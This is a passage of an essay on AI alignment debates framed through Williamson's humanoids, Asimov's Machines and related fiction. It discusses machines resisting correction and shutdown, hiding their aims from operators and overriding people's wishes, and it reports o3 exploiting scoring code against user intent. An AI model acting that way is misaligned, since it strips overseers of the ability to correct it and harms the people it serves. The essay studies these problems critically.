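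Another participant put Barnett's point in terms of program length. A few lines of code can now call GPT and ask it what is good, so a pointer to human values can be very short. Somebody objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and doesn't solve any part of the problem. Others thought this comparison was unfair, because a stranger lacks context and thinks more slowly than the machine, while a language model can be part of the machine.

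A language model can provide more information than the comparison with the phone call suggests, but the comparison is fair about motivation. The humanoids could consult anyone in Two Rivers, and Underhill, Aurora and Sledge gave them very clear answers without being asked. They lacked a reason to act on those answers. The word "obey" in the Prime Directive should have given them one, but they put protection first.

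Using such a function as a target also creates a problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that answers optimized hard against a learned model of human preferences eventually got worse when judged by a better standard. A language model that judges ordinary outcomes as well as most people do might still rate a strange plan highly if a powerful optimizer had found it by searching for high ratings. In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the hard part was making powerful AIs care robustly, meaning without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations, and under much stronger optimization. He said he would change his mind if, for instance, developers could produce, without adding filters, models that users couldn't talk out of their safeguards.

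Someone else asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The question is reasonable, because training a model to be helpful may turn its knowledge of what people want into something like a motive. But a model's behavior can sometimes show that it knows what people want and doesn't act on it. OpenAI's o3 exploited METR's scoring code on some tasks, even though it consistently answered, when METR asked, that doing so wasn't in line with what the user intended.

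Barnett restated his view a year later and admitted that his wording had been careless. His main point was that people around 2015 had imagined an AI that would follow an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" so literally that it caused disaster, and that language models usually don't behave like this. He is right about everyday requests. Loosemore was also partly right, since neural networks trained on human writing are closer to his web of weak constraints than to the logical machines he criticized, and take instructions much less literally. The example of o3 shows that understanding instructions this way doesn't guarantee good motives.

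### What the early texts warned about

Both sides appeal to what Yudkowsky wrote between 2007 and 2011. One participant remarked that someone who has just read the essays knows their contents better than someone who remembers them from 2008, and this applies to Yudkowsky too.

The 2007 essay on the burning building supports Yudkowsky's account of what it argues. He classes the Outcome Pump with the genies for which "No wish is safe." The pump has no mind, so only the outcome it pursues matters. But the essay also supports Barnett. It presents writing an adequate wish as an enormous task, and Barnett thinks a language model can now largely supply the judgments that the wish would have to contain.

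Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which Loosemore quotes, describes the machine with the smiling faces. A network learns a poor idea of happiness from its examples, and the programmers make that idea the machine's goal. The machine appears to work during development and turns catastrophic once it is more intelligent than its programmers. The fault begins as a kind of ignorance, but greater intelligence doesn't correct it, so the final fault is indifference.

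Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2011, when he complained that even competent programmers imagine an AI as a spirit that reads its own code, sees what the programmer really meant, and corrects the mistake. Bensinger made the same argument two years later. Yudkowsky's complaint makes it very hard to maintain that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky does seem to have expected machines to master language late. In 2010, he replied "Well said" to someone's claim that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language abilities like those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 to come so early. If understanding had arrived only shortly before superintelligence, people would have had little time to use it to build safer goals.

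Other writers close to Yudkowsky also emphasized that goals are hard to state. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered programming an AI, before it escapes human control, to want what people want, but objected that "it is difficult to specify what we want."

Yudkowsky is therefore more reliable on the early writers' view that a dangerous machine would lack the right motive, and Barnett on their view that its programmers would lack an adequate statement of that motive. The early writers had little reason to separate the two problems, because they usually imagined a machine that would faithfully pursue whatever function it was given. As Barnett points out, Bensinger's genie cares too much about its stated goal and not at all about the intention behind it. Soares now thinks most of the difficulty lies in aiming a powerful AI at anything at all,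 a worry that is much less prominent in the passages from 2007 to 2011 that the two sides quote.

### Comparing models with fictional machines

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared the choices of language models with those of machines in fiction. The researchers had a language model list 824 works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, 95 of them scientific books, and recall the key moments in each. For every moment, the model described the situation, the action the machine took, and some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers. People judged 264 answers to 51 questions, and the researchers used the judgments they agreed on as the standard.

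The fictional machines' actions matched human judgment 21.2 percent of the time. A version of Google's Gemini matched it 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when the researchers added a "constitution", a set of written rules generated from other science fiction scenes. When they gave Gemini a hostile prompt, it matched human judgment 23.3 percent of the time without the constitution and 92.3 percent with it.

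The large gap between the models and the fictional machines comes partly from the study's design. Science fiction writers need conflict, so their machines' memorable decisions tend to be bad. The researchers also scored each fictional machine only on what it did, but scored the models on whether they marked each listed answer as acceptable. Judging a written answer tests knowledge and is much easier than holding to that answer while pursuing a goal. Some scenes are also inaccurate. In the question about *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this error and argue that a benchmark inspired by fiction doesn't have to match the originals.

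The hostile prompt is more informative because it made Gemini's answers almost as bad as those of the fictional machines, while presumably leaving the model's knowledge of right and wrong intact. This is some evidence that the knowledge doesn't reliably control the output, although the high score with the constitution suggests that fairly simple instructions can restore that control.

The benchmark would also be poor at detecting humanoids. One answer that both the human judges and Gemini approved for Skynet begins with a promise to "prioritize minimizing harm and loss of life above all else." A humanoid could sincerely give that answer. The promise goes wrong when someone applies it to kitchen knives and candy. Reasonable people disagree about where protection should stop, so a test that relies on agreement between judges will tend to leave out such cases.

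### A constitution with reasons

Developers have tried to write down limits on how far AI should go to protect people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests. The humanoids would say they do too. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. Sledge tried to change the Prime Directive in a similar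 way.

Explaining the reasons for rules should help a machine handle cases the rules don't cover. A humanoid that knew only a rule against taking needles could still take the novels, but if it understood why Aurora should keep her needles, it would have a reason to leave the novels alone too. The explanation helps only if the machine gives it weight, though. The humanoids could probably have written a good account of why people value freedom, since so many people had told them. We would have to look at how models behave, not just at the wording of a document like Anthropic's, to find out whether training on it produces the motive as well as the knowledge.

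On his page about the complexity of value, Yudkowsky also says people should be suspicious of an AI that gives correct moral answers with no apparent source, because it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. This worry applies less to language models, whose moral knowledge has an obvious source in the text they learned from. Still, a model that cares and one that only seeks approval could give the same answers.

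A safe machine may not need a complete human morality. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI that follows instructions safely can have somewhat strange motives without causing disaster, and that its most important trait is rejecting options for rogue behavior. In Two Rivers, a humanoid with very odd ideas about candy would have done little harm if it had reliably left when asked. The clumsy android understood far less about the Underhills but was much safer to live with because it stopped when told.

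### Genies and caregivers

If the hard part is making a machine care, the humanoids illustrate it better than literal-minded genies do. In a 2017 talk, Soares used one such genie, the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, because the broom's goal leaves out other things that Mickey Mouse cares about. The broom is a good example of a badly stated goal, but it also encourages the hope that a cleverer broom would notice the flood and realize what Mickey wanted. Williamson's humanoids have that cleverness, and it makes things worse for the people they serve.

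The difference comes partly from the machines' jobs. Christian (2025) observes in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that some of the earliest science fiction about living with machines portrayed technology as a kind of caregiver. Unlike a genie, which needs only the words of a wish, a caregiver has to pay attention to the person. A story about a bad caregiver can therefore show someone being closely attended to without their wishes being respected, which is difficult to show in a story about an enchanted broom.

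The humanoids are an imperfect example, because they have an opinion about the wishes they override. One of them accuses Underhill of not knowing good from evil. It sounds like an arrogant doctor, and a reader might conclude that the humanoids needed some humility. Bensinger's genie doesn't look down on anyone. It can agree that people are wise and that its programmers made a terrible mistake, and still carry on, because its goal doesn't refer to what the programmers meant.

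## Changing the people who object, and preventing correction

A machine told to make people happy or to win their approval can meet that goal by changing the people. This is a problem for an obvious fix to Bensinger's genie, which is to give it a goal that refers to people.

### Smiles and electrodes

A goal defined by contentment measures the gap between what people want and what they have. Suppose a woman wants 8 units of freedom and has 2, and a machine loses one point for each unit of difference. Raising her freedom to 8 gives the machine a perfect score, and so does lowering her wish to 2. If changing her mind is easier than changing her circumstances, the machine will change her mind.

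Nick Bostrom gave the best-known examples of perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his first example, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to "make us smile," and it paralyzes people's facial muscles into constant smiles. When the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centers. Each goal is better than the last, but the machine still alters people's bodies because that is easier than improving their lives.

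In 2001, Bill Hibbard seriously proposed something fairly similar to these examples, which critics can call caricatures because no sensible engineer would give a real machine a three-word goal. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them.

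Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained this way could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Every smile in the training pictures would belong to a person, so the machine could not learn from them that the person matters more than the shape of the mouth.

Hibbard's reply that such a powerful machine would know the difference between a drawing and a person addresses the tiny smiley faces but not the electrodes. A recognizer that never confused the two would still correctly classify someone with an electrode in her pleasure center as showing every sign of happiness. Better recognition might even help the machine place the electrode. The harder problem is that a machine can produce real happiness in ways people would reject, which Yudkowsky's example obscured by making the dispute look like one about accurate perception.

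Programmers could try to prevent this by having the machine judge every future by what people want now, before it has acted on them. Most people now don't want electrodes in their brains, so the machine would gain nothing by implanting them. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A machine that always followed the wishes people had in 1850 would have worked against many reforms that most people now support. To allow such changes but rule out the electrodes, the machine would need to know how persuasion and education differ from tampering, and nobody has a short definition of that either.

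### Small pushes in one direction

A machine could also change what people want without touching their brains. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, criticize the common view that an AI is safe if it does what people intend. They think this view treats intentions as already fixed, when biology, society and the machine all help to form them. A system that tries to satisfy people's intentions therefore has an incentive to make those intentions easier to satisfy. It might recommend actions to someone every day until she stopped considering most of the alternatives.

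She loses agency, by which they mean people's power to control their present and future goals. This can happen even if the machine does not seek power for itself, lie to her, or force her to do anything, and she may feel fully in control throughout.

To test this, Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who take advice from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. The systems learned by trial and error which actions to recommend. They developed biases purely by chance, and the interaction could amplify those biases. When the systems could also affect people's values, those values changed drastically, even though the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

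A weak influence can outweigh a stronger one if the weak one is consistent and the stronger one is random. If other people push someone's opinion by 10 units a day, in a random direction each day, the pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 days they typically leave a change of about 1,000 units, because random steps add up with the square root of their number. If a machine pushes the same opinion by only 1 unit a day, but always in the same direction, its pushes add up to 10,000 units over that time. This assumes that the person never notices and pushes back, and simulated people are a poor guide to how often real people would.

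The three researchers want AI systems to score how well they preserve people's agency separately from their other goals, and they suggest hard limits on how much a system may influence people's values. They also argue that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether people are keeping their agency, since people can't foresee the effects of machines much cleverer than they are. Readers of Williamson may find this alarming, because his humanoids also think they judge better than the people they look after, and Underhill has no way to appeal. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of agency might force people to make choices they would rather leave to somebody else.

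### The operations on Wing IV and in Two Rivers

Sledge warns Underhill that the humanoids are good at removing unhappy memories from people's minds, along with "purposes that threaten their discharge of the Prime Directive." Removing the memories makes people content, and removing the purposes protects the machines from opposition. In the text that Moskowitz reprints, Sledge tries three times to return to Wing IV with weapons. On the last attempt, the humanoids seize his ship and remove both the memories and the purposes from the men who came with him.

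The first kind of treatment resembles Bostrom's electrodes, but the humanoids begin by building palaces, cooking splendid dinners and giving violin lessons, and then operate on people who are still unhappy. A machine with their surgical skill whose only goal was contentment could have operated immediately. The humanoids also have orders to serve and to guard, so contentment is at most part of what they pursue.

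Even so, the humanoids count an operation as a success. On the last drive home, the humanoid promises Underhill that he will be happy, because "Our service is perfect, at last," and offers Sledge as proof. By then Sledge no longer remembers why he hated them. The humanoids have changed his wishes to fit the world they offer, and they see no difference between this and satisfying the wishes he had. Here Williamson gives the technical reason as well as the outcome, but he doesn't apply it to every machine that aims at contentment.

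Finally, Underhill claims that he is perfectly happy. If the humanoids judged happiness only by what people say, the lie would work, and everyone would learn to tell it. But the humanoid has noticed him shuddering. It accurately reads his face, voice and body, as Hibbard's machines would. Hibbard wanted this skill to make people safer, but in the car it makes it harder for Underhill to keep his own mind. Williamson doesn't reveal whether the humanoid believes Underhill.

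### An ending that readers could not agree on

*The Humanoids* takes the same idea further. Its hero, the physicist Clay Forester, sees the humanoids respond to his wife Ruth's complaints of boredom by giving her a drug that erases her memory and leaves her cheerful. He joins a band of rebels with psychic powers and travels to Wing IV, hoping to alter or abolish the Prime Directive. He fails, and the humanoids treat him against his will. He wakes thirty years later and can no longer see any reason to resist. Another rebel has also become enthusiastic about the humanoids.

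In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson explained how he came to write this. Campbell, the editor, suggested the psychic powers. He had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on them at Duke University and sent Williamson to read about the work. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half persuaded for a few days. He planned for the humanoids to acquire the powers and use them to brainwash everyone completely, which would make the ending a tragedy told from the viewpoint of people who wrongly thought they were happy.

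Many readers missed the tragedy. Williamson told McCaffery that he had seen reviews from probably 50 newspapers and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He was recalling this more than thirty years later, and there can hardly be 50 distinct readings, but reviewers did disagree. McCaffery himself asked where Williamson got the idea of having psychic powers defeat the robots. A Kirkus review of the 1996 edition of Williamson's two stories calls the novel more hopeful than the novelette. One reader of the novel enjoyed being able to see the ending as either Forester's awakening from a delusional hatred or brainwashing.

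Williamson regarded this ambiguity as a failure, but it illustrates the problem with contentment better than a plainly tragic ending would have. Readers know what Forester believed before his treatment, and they still disagree about whether the humanoids cured him or damaged him. Forester's opinion can't settle the matter, because the treatment produced it. A machine that scored only how content he was would give both outcomes the highest score, so it would have no reason to check which had occurred.

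### Happiness by constitutional amendment

James Gunn, who wrote the novel *Star Bridge* (1955) with Williamson, imagined a society whose official goal is happiness in *The Joy Makers* (1961). The book joins three magazine stories from the mid-1950s, which Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) describes as successive stages of that society.

The first stage looks much like the humanoids' arrival in Two Rivers. A company called Hedonics, Inc. sells happiness and promises to take care of its customers' needs. The businessman Josh Hunt is suspicious, but his wife signs up for the full treatment, and he discovers that half his life savings now belong to the company. He tries to bring the company down and fails. According to Kirkus Reviews, he later changes his mind and wants to join, but isn't allowed to.

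By the second stage, in 2035, the pursuit of happiness has become compulsory. Fantasy Literature's review, *The Joy Makers*, dates this to a 2004 constitutional amendment. Highly trained psychiatrists called Hedonists keep everyone happy. One of them, Morgan, finds that all the others have given in to power and fantasy and now supply pleasure instead of happiness. In the last stage, a man returns from Venus, where settlers still live a hard pioneering life, and tries to break a machine's hold over a captive population on Earth.

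Hedonics changes people's desires as well as their circumstances. The nakanapie.pl catalogue entry for *The Joy Makers* describes it as a science of manipulating what people want. Gunn therefore comes closer than Williamson to the general claim that a society which aims only at happiness will eventually alter its members. Pleasure also serves as a proxy for happiness and ends up displacing it. Gunn blames this on the Hedonists' corruption. But an AI could make the same substitution without being corrupt, as in Bostrom's examples, where the machine pursues its goal exactly.

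### Why complicated values call for correction

People's objections to what a machine is doing are also the best evidence that its goal is flawed. After the humanoids operate on the assassin on Wing IV, he is content and no longer someone who might explain to others why he came. If they had operated on all such people before Sledge saw the assassin's hatred, Sledge might never have learned that the directive needed changing.

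Losing this evidence is more serious if human values are complicated. Suppose that an adequate description of them needs 200 clauses, and that each clause has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the whole description has about a 13 percent chance of being right (0.99 to the power of 200), and on average it will contain two errors. Some errors will show up only in situations that the people writing the description didn't imagine, so nobody can expect to find them all beforehand.

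Makers who can revise the description have much less to fear from those two errors, because they can watch the machine at work, listen to complaints and fix the faulty clauses. This is why people who think that values are complex and fragile want machines to be corrigible, which means letting their makers correct them or switch them off. Complexity makes mistakes more likely, and fragility makes them more harmful if nobody fixes them. A short, simple goal can also be wrong, so the need for correction doesn't depend entirely on complexity.

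Correction also has to come in time. Grace's hope that people will correct AI faster than its influence grows is reasonable for a fault like the ban on needles, which somebody could reverse the next day. It is less reasonable for Sledge's operation, since changing the directive back to what he wanted would not restore his memory. In Yudkowsky's story about Mars, the machine lets people vote it out of existence, but the husbands and wives remain on different planets.

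### Why a fixed goal resists change

A machine with the wrong goal may have a reason to prevent its correction. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained why in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Like the mind that lacks boredom, an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has. After the change it would pursue something else, so its current goal would be achieved less fully.

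Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and an arsonist who would change its goal so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would be happy with the change afterward, but it has to decide whether to allow it while it still wants books to survive.

The same reasoning applies when the proposed change is an improvement. Suppose the humanoids' Central cares only about injuries and expects 1,000 a year under the present directive. Sledge wants to amend the directive to let people drive, play football and use knives. The Central predicts that this would raise injuries to 5,000 a year, so it refuses. It ignores the pleasure that millions of people would take in driving and football, because the present directive gives that pleasure no value. It would refuse even if it had no fear of death and no pride in its own judgment.

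The argument assumes an agent that cares about future results and can foresee how a change to its goal would affect them. A program that answers one question at a time, and has no goal for what happens afterward, has no reason to resist such a change. A machine that was unsure of its goal, and took its makers' attempt to change it as evidence of a mistake, would have a reason to cooperate, at least until it became confident that it knew better than they did.

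Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to describe a cooperative machine more precisely in *Corrigibility* (2015). It would have to tolerate its makers' attempts to correct it, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should also keep its safety mechanisms working and pass them on to any new machines it builds.

They found that simple ways of adding an off switch fail. If the machine expects to score more by running, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If it expects to score more by shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten somebody else into pressing it. Its designers can try to make the two scores equal, but then the machine has no reason to repair the switch when it breaks or to install one in its successors. The four researchers left the problem unsolved.

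### Sledge's lock

Sledge had a good reason for making the humanoids hard to change. If anyone could correct them, so could the politicians and soldiers he had fled, who hoped to loot other planets. Mitelut and colleagues distinguish between harm from misuse of AI and harm from accidents. Sledge guarded so thoroughly against misuse that he couldn't correct the humanoids when they caused harm by accident.

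Sledge might have kept a key that let him change the machines, but an enemy could then have stolen it or forced him to use it. Anyone who wants a corrigible machine has to decide who may correct it, and after the war on Wing IV, Sledge had reason to fear choosing wrongly.

Sledge kept an immunity that protected him from the humanoids but gave him no authority over them. It also ranked too low to be much use. The humanoid that switches off his weapon tells him that its orders to respect his freedom are "subordinate to the Prime Directive, as you know." A safeguard fails most simply when it ranks below the goal it limits, because the machine will then respect it only while doing so does not interfere with the goal.

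Omohundro argues that a machine with an ordinary goal works out for itself that it should protect the goal. The humanoids might not have done this, since Sledge says he built the Central to protect the directive from human meddling, and that "It did—even from my own." A reader can therefore blame this built-in protection and suppose that the humanoids would have accepted the amendment without it.

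The humanoids add a good deal to Sledge's defenses. After the assassin's attack, they decide that the existing precautions are not enough and prepare to move the whole population off the planet. They keep every human at least three light-years from the Central and guard it with patrol ships. These are intelligent ways to protect a goal, but Sledge had told them to protect it, so the steps don't show that the humanoids would have thought of doing so unprompted.

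Williamson also attributed the humanoids' permanence to their perfection. He told McCaffery that he began *The Humanoids* partly convinced that perfect machines could never be destroyed. "With Folded Hands" has the outcome that the later writers fear, in which a machine shuts out its own designer, but it gives a different cause.

### The Machines shake the boat

Asimov gave the missing reason three years later in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). Four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and famine are over. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small faults that the Machines should have prevented. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain has fallen behind, and a food plant in China has laid off some of its workers.

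Byerley visits the four regions and hears that there is nothing to worry about. The official in charge of the tropics calls his Machine just a labor-saving device that people could do without. The head of the northern region says the Machine is only a tool and people still have to think of the right questions. Byerley then notices that several of the men involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society and ban its members from responsible posts.

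Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, tells him that disobedience wouldn't work. Each time an executive departs from the Machine's advice, the Machine adds the departure to its data. If he always cuts a recommended figure by a tenth, for example, a Machine aiming for 900 tons of steel will recommend 1,000, and he will cut it to 900, believing that he has overruled the Machine.

Calvin then explains the faults. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so the First Law now forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. Calvin concludes, "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." They are causing the faults deliberately, to remove their opponents from positions of influence. One man loses his factory and gets a lesser job in a competitor's plant. The canal's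 engineer resigns after his Machine blames him for a miscalculation, though he swears it gave him a different answer the first time.

This is Omohundro's argument, nearly sixty years before he made it. Calvin derives the Machines' self-preservation from their duty to people, as a step that almost any long-term goal would require, rather than from Asimov's Third Law, which orders robots to preserve themselves. Byerley points out that she is guessing, and she admits it. The Machine won't confirm her guess. When Byerley asked it about the faults, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin thinks an honest answer would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the Machine can't allow.

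The Machines are much gentler than the humanoids. They don't operate on anyone, and they harm individuals only slightly. But they fail most of the tests in *Corrigibility*. They deceive the people who run them and compensate for attempts to overrule them, and Calvin predicts that Byerley will be hampered at every turn if he acts against the Society, even though he would be defending the Machines. Unlike Underhill, who knows what has happened to him, the officials still feel that they are in charge, which Mitelut and colleagues regard as one of the main dangers of advanced AI.

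Deseret News, retelling the story in March 2026, notes that Asimov leaves the reader to choose between Byerley, who calls the situation horrible, and Calvin, who suggests that it may be wonderful. If the Machines are right about what is good for humanity, it doesn't matter much that nobody can correct them. Calvin assumes they are right, and says that only the Machines know whether people would be better off in cities, on farms or under a caste system.

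But she and Byerley decide what harms humanity in a single exchange. She suggests economic disruption, and he agrees. Neither mentions freedom, truth or the engineer's reputation. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks, a definition reached so quickly has very likely left something out, and by the time Byerley begins to have doubts, he can no longer add it.

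## Whether the stories are about freedom rather than badly stated goals

Even if Calvin and Byerley had defined harm to humanity perfectly, and the Machines had followed the definition without error, people would still have no say in how the Machines ran the world. Some readers think this loss of control is the only thing wrong in stories about protective machines, and that the wording of the machine's goal has little to do with it. If they are right, Williamson was writing about liberty, and later writers on AI have misread his story as one about badly stated goals.

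### The crib in the Sierra Madre

Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" immediately after the Second World War, when fear of the atomic bomb had just entered science fiction. The story grew out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the bomb made science fiction writers more ambivalent about robots, and even Asimov published his first story about a sinister one in March 1947, four months before Williamson's appeared.

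Williamson got the specific idea from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut and his robot companion, which gravity, heat, cold and radiation could not hurt. When he reread it, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways. He wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive." In that theme, the destruction comes from the machine's superiority, with no mention of a badly worded goal or a loss of liberty. That superiority makes Gay give up the violin, and Sledge suspects that the humanoids have given the whole human race an inferiority complex.

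Williamson recognized another source of the story only much later. He spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother feared kidnappers, scorpions, bears and mountain lions. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it when he needed to be crawling on the mud floor, which had scorpions on it. He felt frustrated by people he loved and so couldn't hate. He believed this had left him with a deep distrust of "benevolent protection", and that this distrust became the governing emotion of the story.

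McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for anything protective that becomes constricting, from a seat belt to a family or a government. Williamson agreed and said that most mature fiction gets its interest from individuals in conflict with their society.

These remarks make it unlikely that Williamson set out to show how hard it is to write a rule. They are weaker evidence that he was defending liberty as such. He was speaking in the mid-1980s, nearly forty years after he wrote the story. The crib is also an awkward example for a defender of self-rule, because the scorpions were real and few people would say that a mother wrongs a two-year-old by being in charge of him. Her mistake was to keep protecting him after it had stopped doing him good, much as the machine in the example of safety and freedom keeps going past (5, 5). Williamson also told McCaffery that total freedom can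 be as destructive as total control. He thought that Western society had exaggerated the freedom of the individual, though he valued that freedom and expected to regret its loss.

### The humanoids as a planned economy

*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) gives a more political version of the argument. Stoddard points out that Asimov's Three Laws and Williamson's Prime Directive rest on the same basic assumptions. Asimov thought robots with such rules could improve human life, while Williamson saw a threat to freedom. Stoddard compares their disagreement to the one over government at the time. Governments had taken a growing part in daily life since 1900. American liberals saw the new agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought the agencies were using the public welfare as an excuse to destroy competitive markets.

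When he reread the stories, Stoddard found that both writers had made the economics explicit. Asimov has his Machines plan production better than any market could, and treats the executives who oppose them as parasites. Williamson's humanoids replace every human business with a single productive system, the role that classical socialism gave to the state. Williamson's story also supports this reading in passages Stoddard doesn't quote. In the Astounding Science Fiction text, a humanoid recommends its legal form as the most efficient plan for the "control and liquidation of private enterprises". When Underhill spends the last of his cash on toys to sell, he finds that the humanoids are already giving toys away.

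The humanoids arrive as a company with a better product, and Underhill's business is failing before any court acts. The story could therefore support a fear of monopolies as easily as a fear of socialism. Stoddard has also written about it for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave it a Hall of Fame award in 2018, but readers who aren't libertarians can still sympathize with Aurora about her needles.

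The political reading would not settle what is wrong with the humanoids either. Opponents of central planning have argued that planners can't know enough about what millions of people want, which resembles the argument that human values are complex. They have also argued that nobody is entitled to plan other people's lives, however well they do it. Better information would help with the first complaint but not the second.

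### Dependence in Forster and Campbell

Earlier writers had different worries. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) described people who live alone in underground cells while a worldwide Machine meets all their needs. They have forgotten that human beings built it, and they put its needs above their own. Anyone who won't worship it risks a punishment called Homelessness. When the Machine breaks down, the hum that people have heard since birth stops, and the silence alone kills many thousands of them (HiLobrow, *The Machine Stops (10)*). Forster called the story a counterblast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells (quoted in NYU's *The Machine Stops*).

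Forster's Machine would be dangerous even if it had a perfect goal and everyone had freely agreed to use it, because it could still fail. Williamson's humanoids show no sign of failing, but Sledge and Underhill try to stop every humanoid on every planet at once. Neither considers that this would cause the kind of disaster Forster describes, because people would suddenly lose the machines that had fed, housed and driven them around for decades.

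John W. Campbell, who bought "With Folded Hands" for *Astounding* but had no part in planning it, had already written about dependence on machines. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), he imagined that humanity had dwindled because machines did all the productive work. In "The Machine", published in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, a thinking machine has looked after people so well that they have become idle and helpless. It concludes that its help is ruining them and leaves the planet for their own good.

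The humanoids might have been like Campbell's Machine if they had had a better objective. The Machine wants people to flourish and understands that they can't while it does everything for them, but it leaves without asking them whether it should.

### A better directive or no directive

The two readings of Williamson's story differ on whether anything would still be wrong in Two Rivers if the humanoids had the best objective anyone could write, with freedom, achievement and everything else given their proper weight. If nothing would be wrong, the original fault was a gap in the objective. If something would still be wrong because the humanoids were making the decisions, the fault was that they ruled people at all, and better goals could not fix it.

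Sledge believes a better objective would work, since he turns to destroying the Central only after it has blocked his amendment. The rebels in the later novel also plan an amendment, which would add that the humanoids "cannot serve or defend any man except at his own command" and cannot restrain anyone against his will. Either change would probably satisfy Aurora.

Underhill is harder to satisfy. He keeps refusing to sign over his property even when he is about to lose his business anyway, because signing has come to mean submission. In Moskowitz's text, the court leaves him his house and car, but he isn't grateful for them. He prefers the cracked plaster and worn carpets of Sledge's apartment to his own glowing walls, and he is glad to find a door that a man can open. An improved directive might well have given him doorknobs, but he would still have known that the humanoids had decided to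 let him have them.

Sledge's immunity supports the reading about freedom even more strongly. Under it he can travel, publish his discoveries and refuse the humanoids' help, so someone listing the goods in his life would probably give him a high score for freedom. But the immunity ranks below the Prime Directive, and the humanoids can set it aside. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere. On this view, Sledge was never free under the humanoids, and giving them better goals would have made them kinder without making him free.

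The word "obey" complicates the test, because the humanoids do obey small orders, but only when obeying doesn't interfere with protecting people. When Sledge collapses and his immunity prevents them from helping him, Underhill tells one to call the doctor for Underhill's own sake, and it agrees at once. But when Sledge forbids a humanoid to touch his weapon, it ignores him.

If Sledge had put obedience first, the humanoids would have been a more capable version of Underhill's old android. That change to their objective would have stopped them from ruling anyone, which is most of what people who care about freedom want. It also fits the view that the objective was at fault. The claim that no objective could have prevented the wrong is therefore too strong, unless the mere existence of such powerful servants is objectionable.

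An obedient machine would bring back Sledge's old fear that the wrong people would give the orders. The rebels' amendment avoids this problem by forbidding the humanoids to restrain anyone against his will, but taken literally, it would also forbid them to restrain a murderer.

The 27-word amendment would return Aurora's needles, novels and candy without mentioning them, because each person would tell the humanoids what she wanted. If the Prime Directive lacks only people's right to run their own lives, a single sentence could supply most of what is missing. The story would then be poor support for Yudkowsky's claim that values are too complex for a short rule, although his claim does not cover rules whose content comes from asking people.

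### Ants and their helpers

The rebels' solution works best when people understand what they are choosing. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens when they don't. He imagines that ants have somehow arranged for humans to serve them. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, rather than looking after them according to human ideas of care.

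The humanoids provide care by their own standards, and they have no excuse for doing so with doorknobs, because Underhill knows what a doorknob is and why he wants one. A machine that served him by his own standards would have fitted the doorknob.

Conitzer then imagines several memoirs of the ants' human helpers. In one, humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from their colonies. They can't use an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond what ants could understand, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences rules on what ants would want if they understood human science. It decides that some ants would like to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly, so humans build the spaceships.

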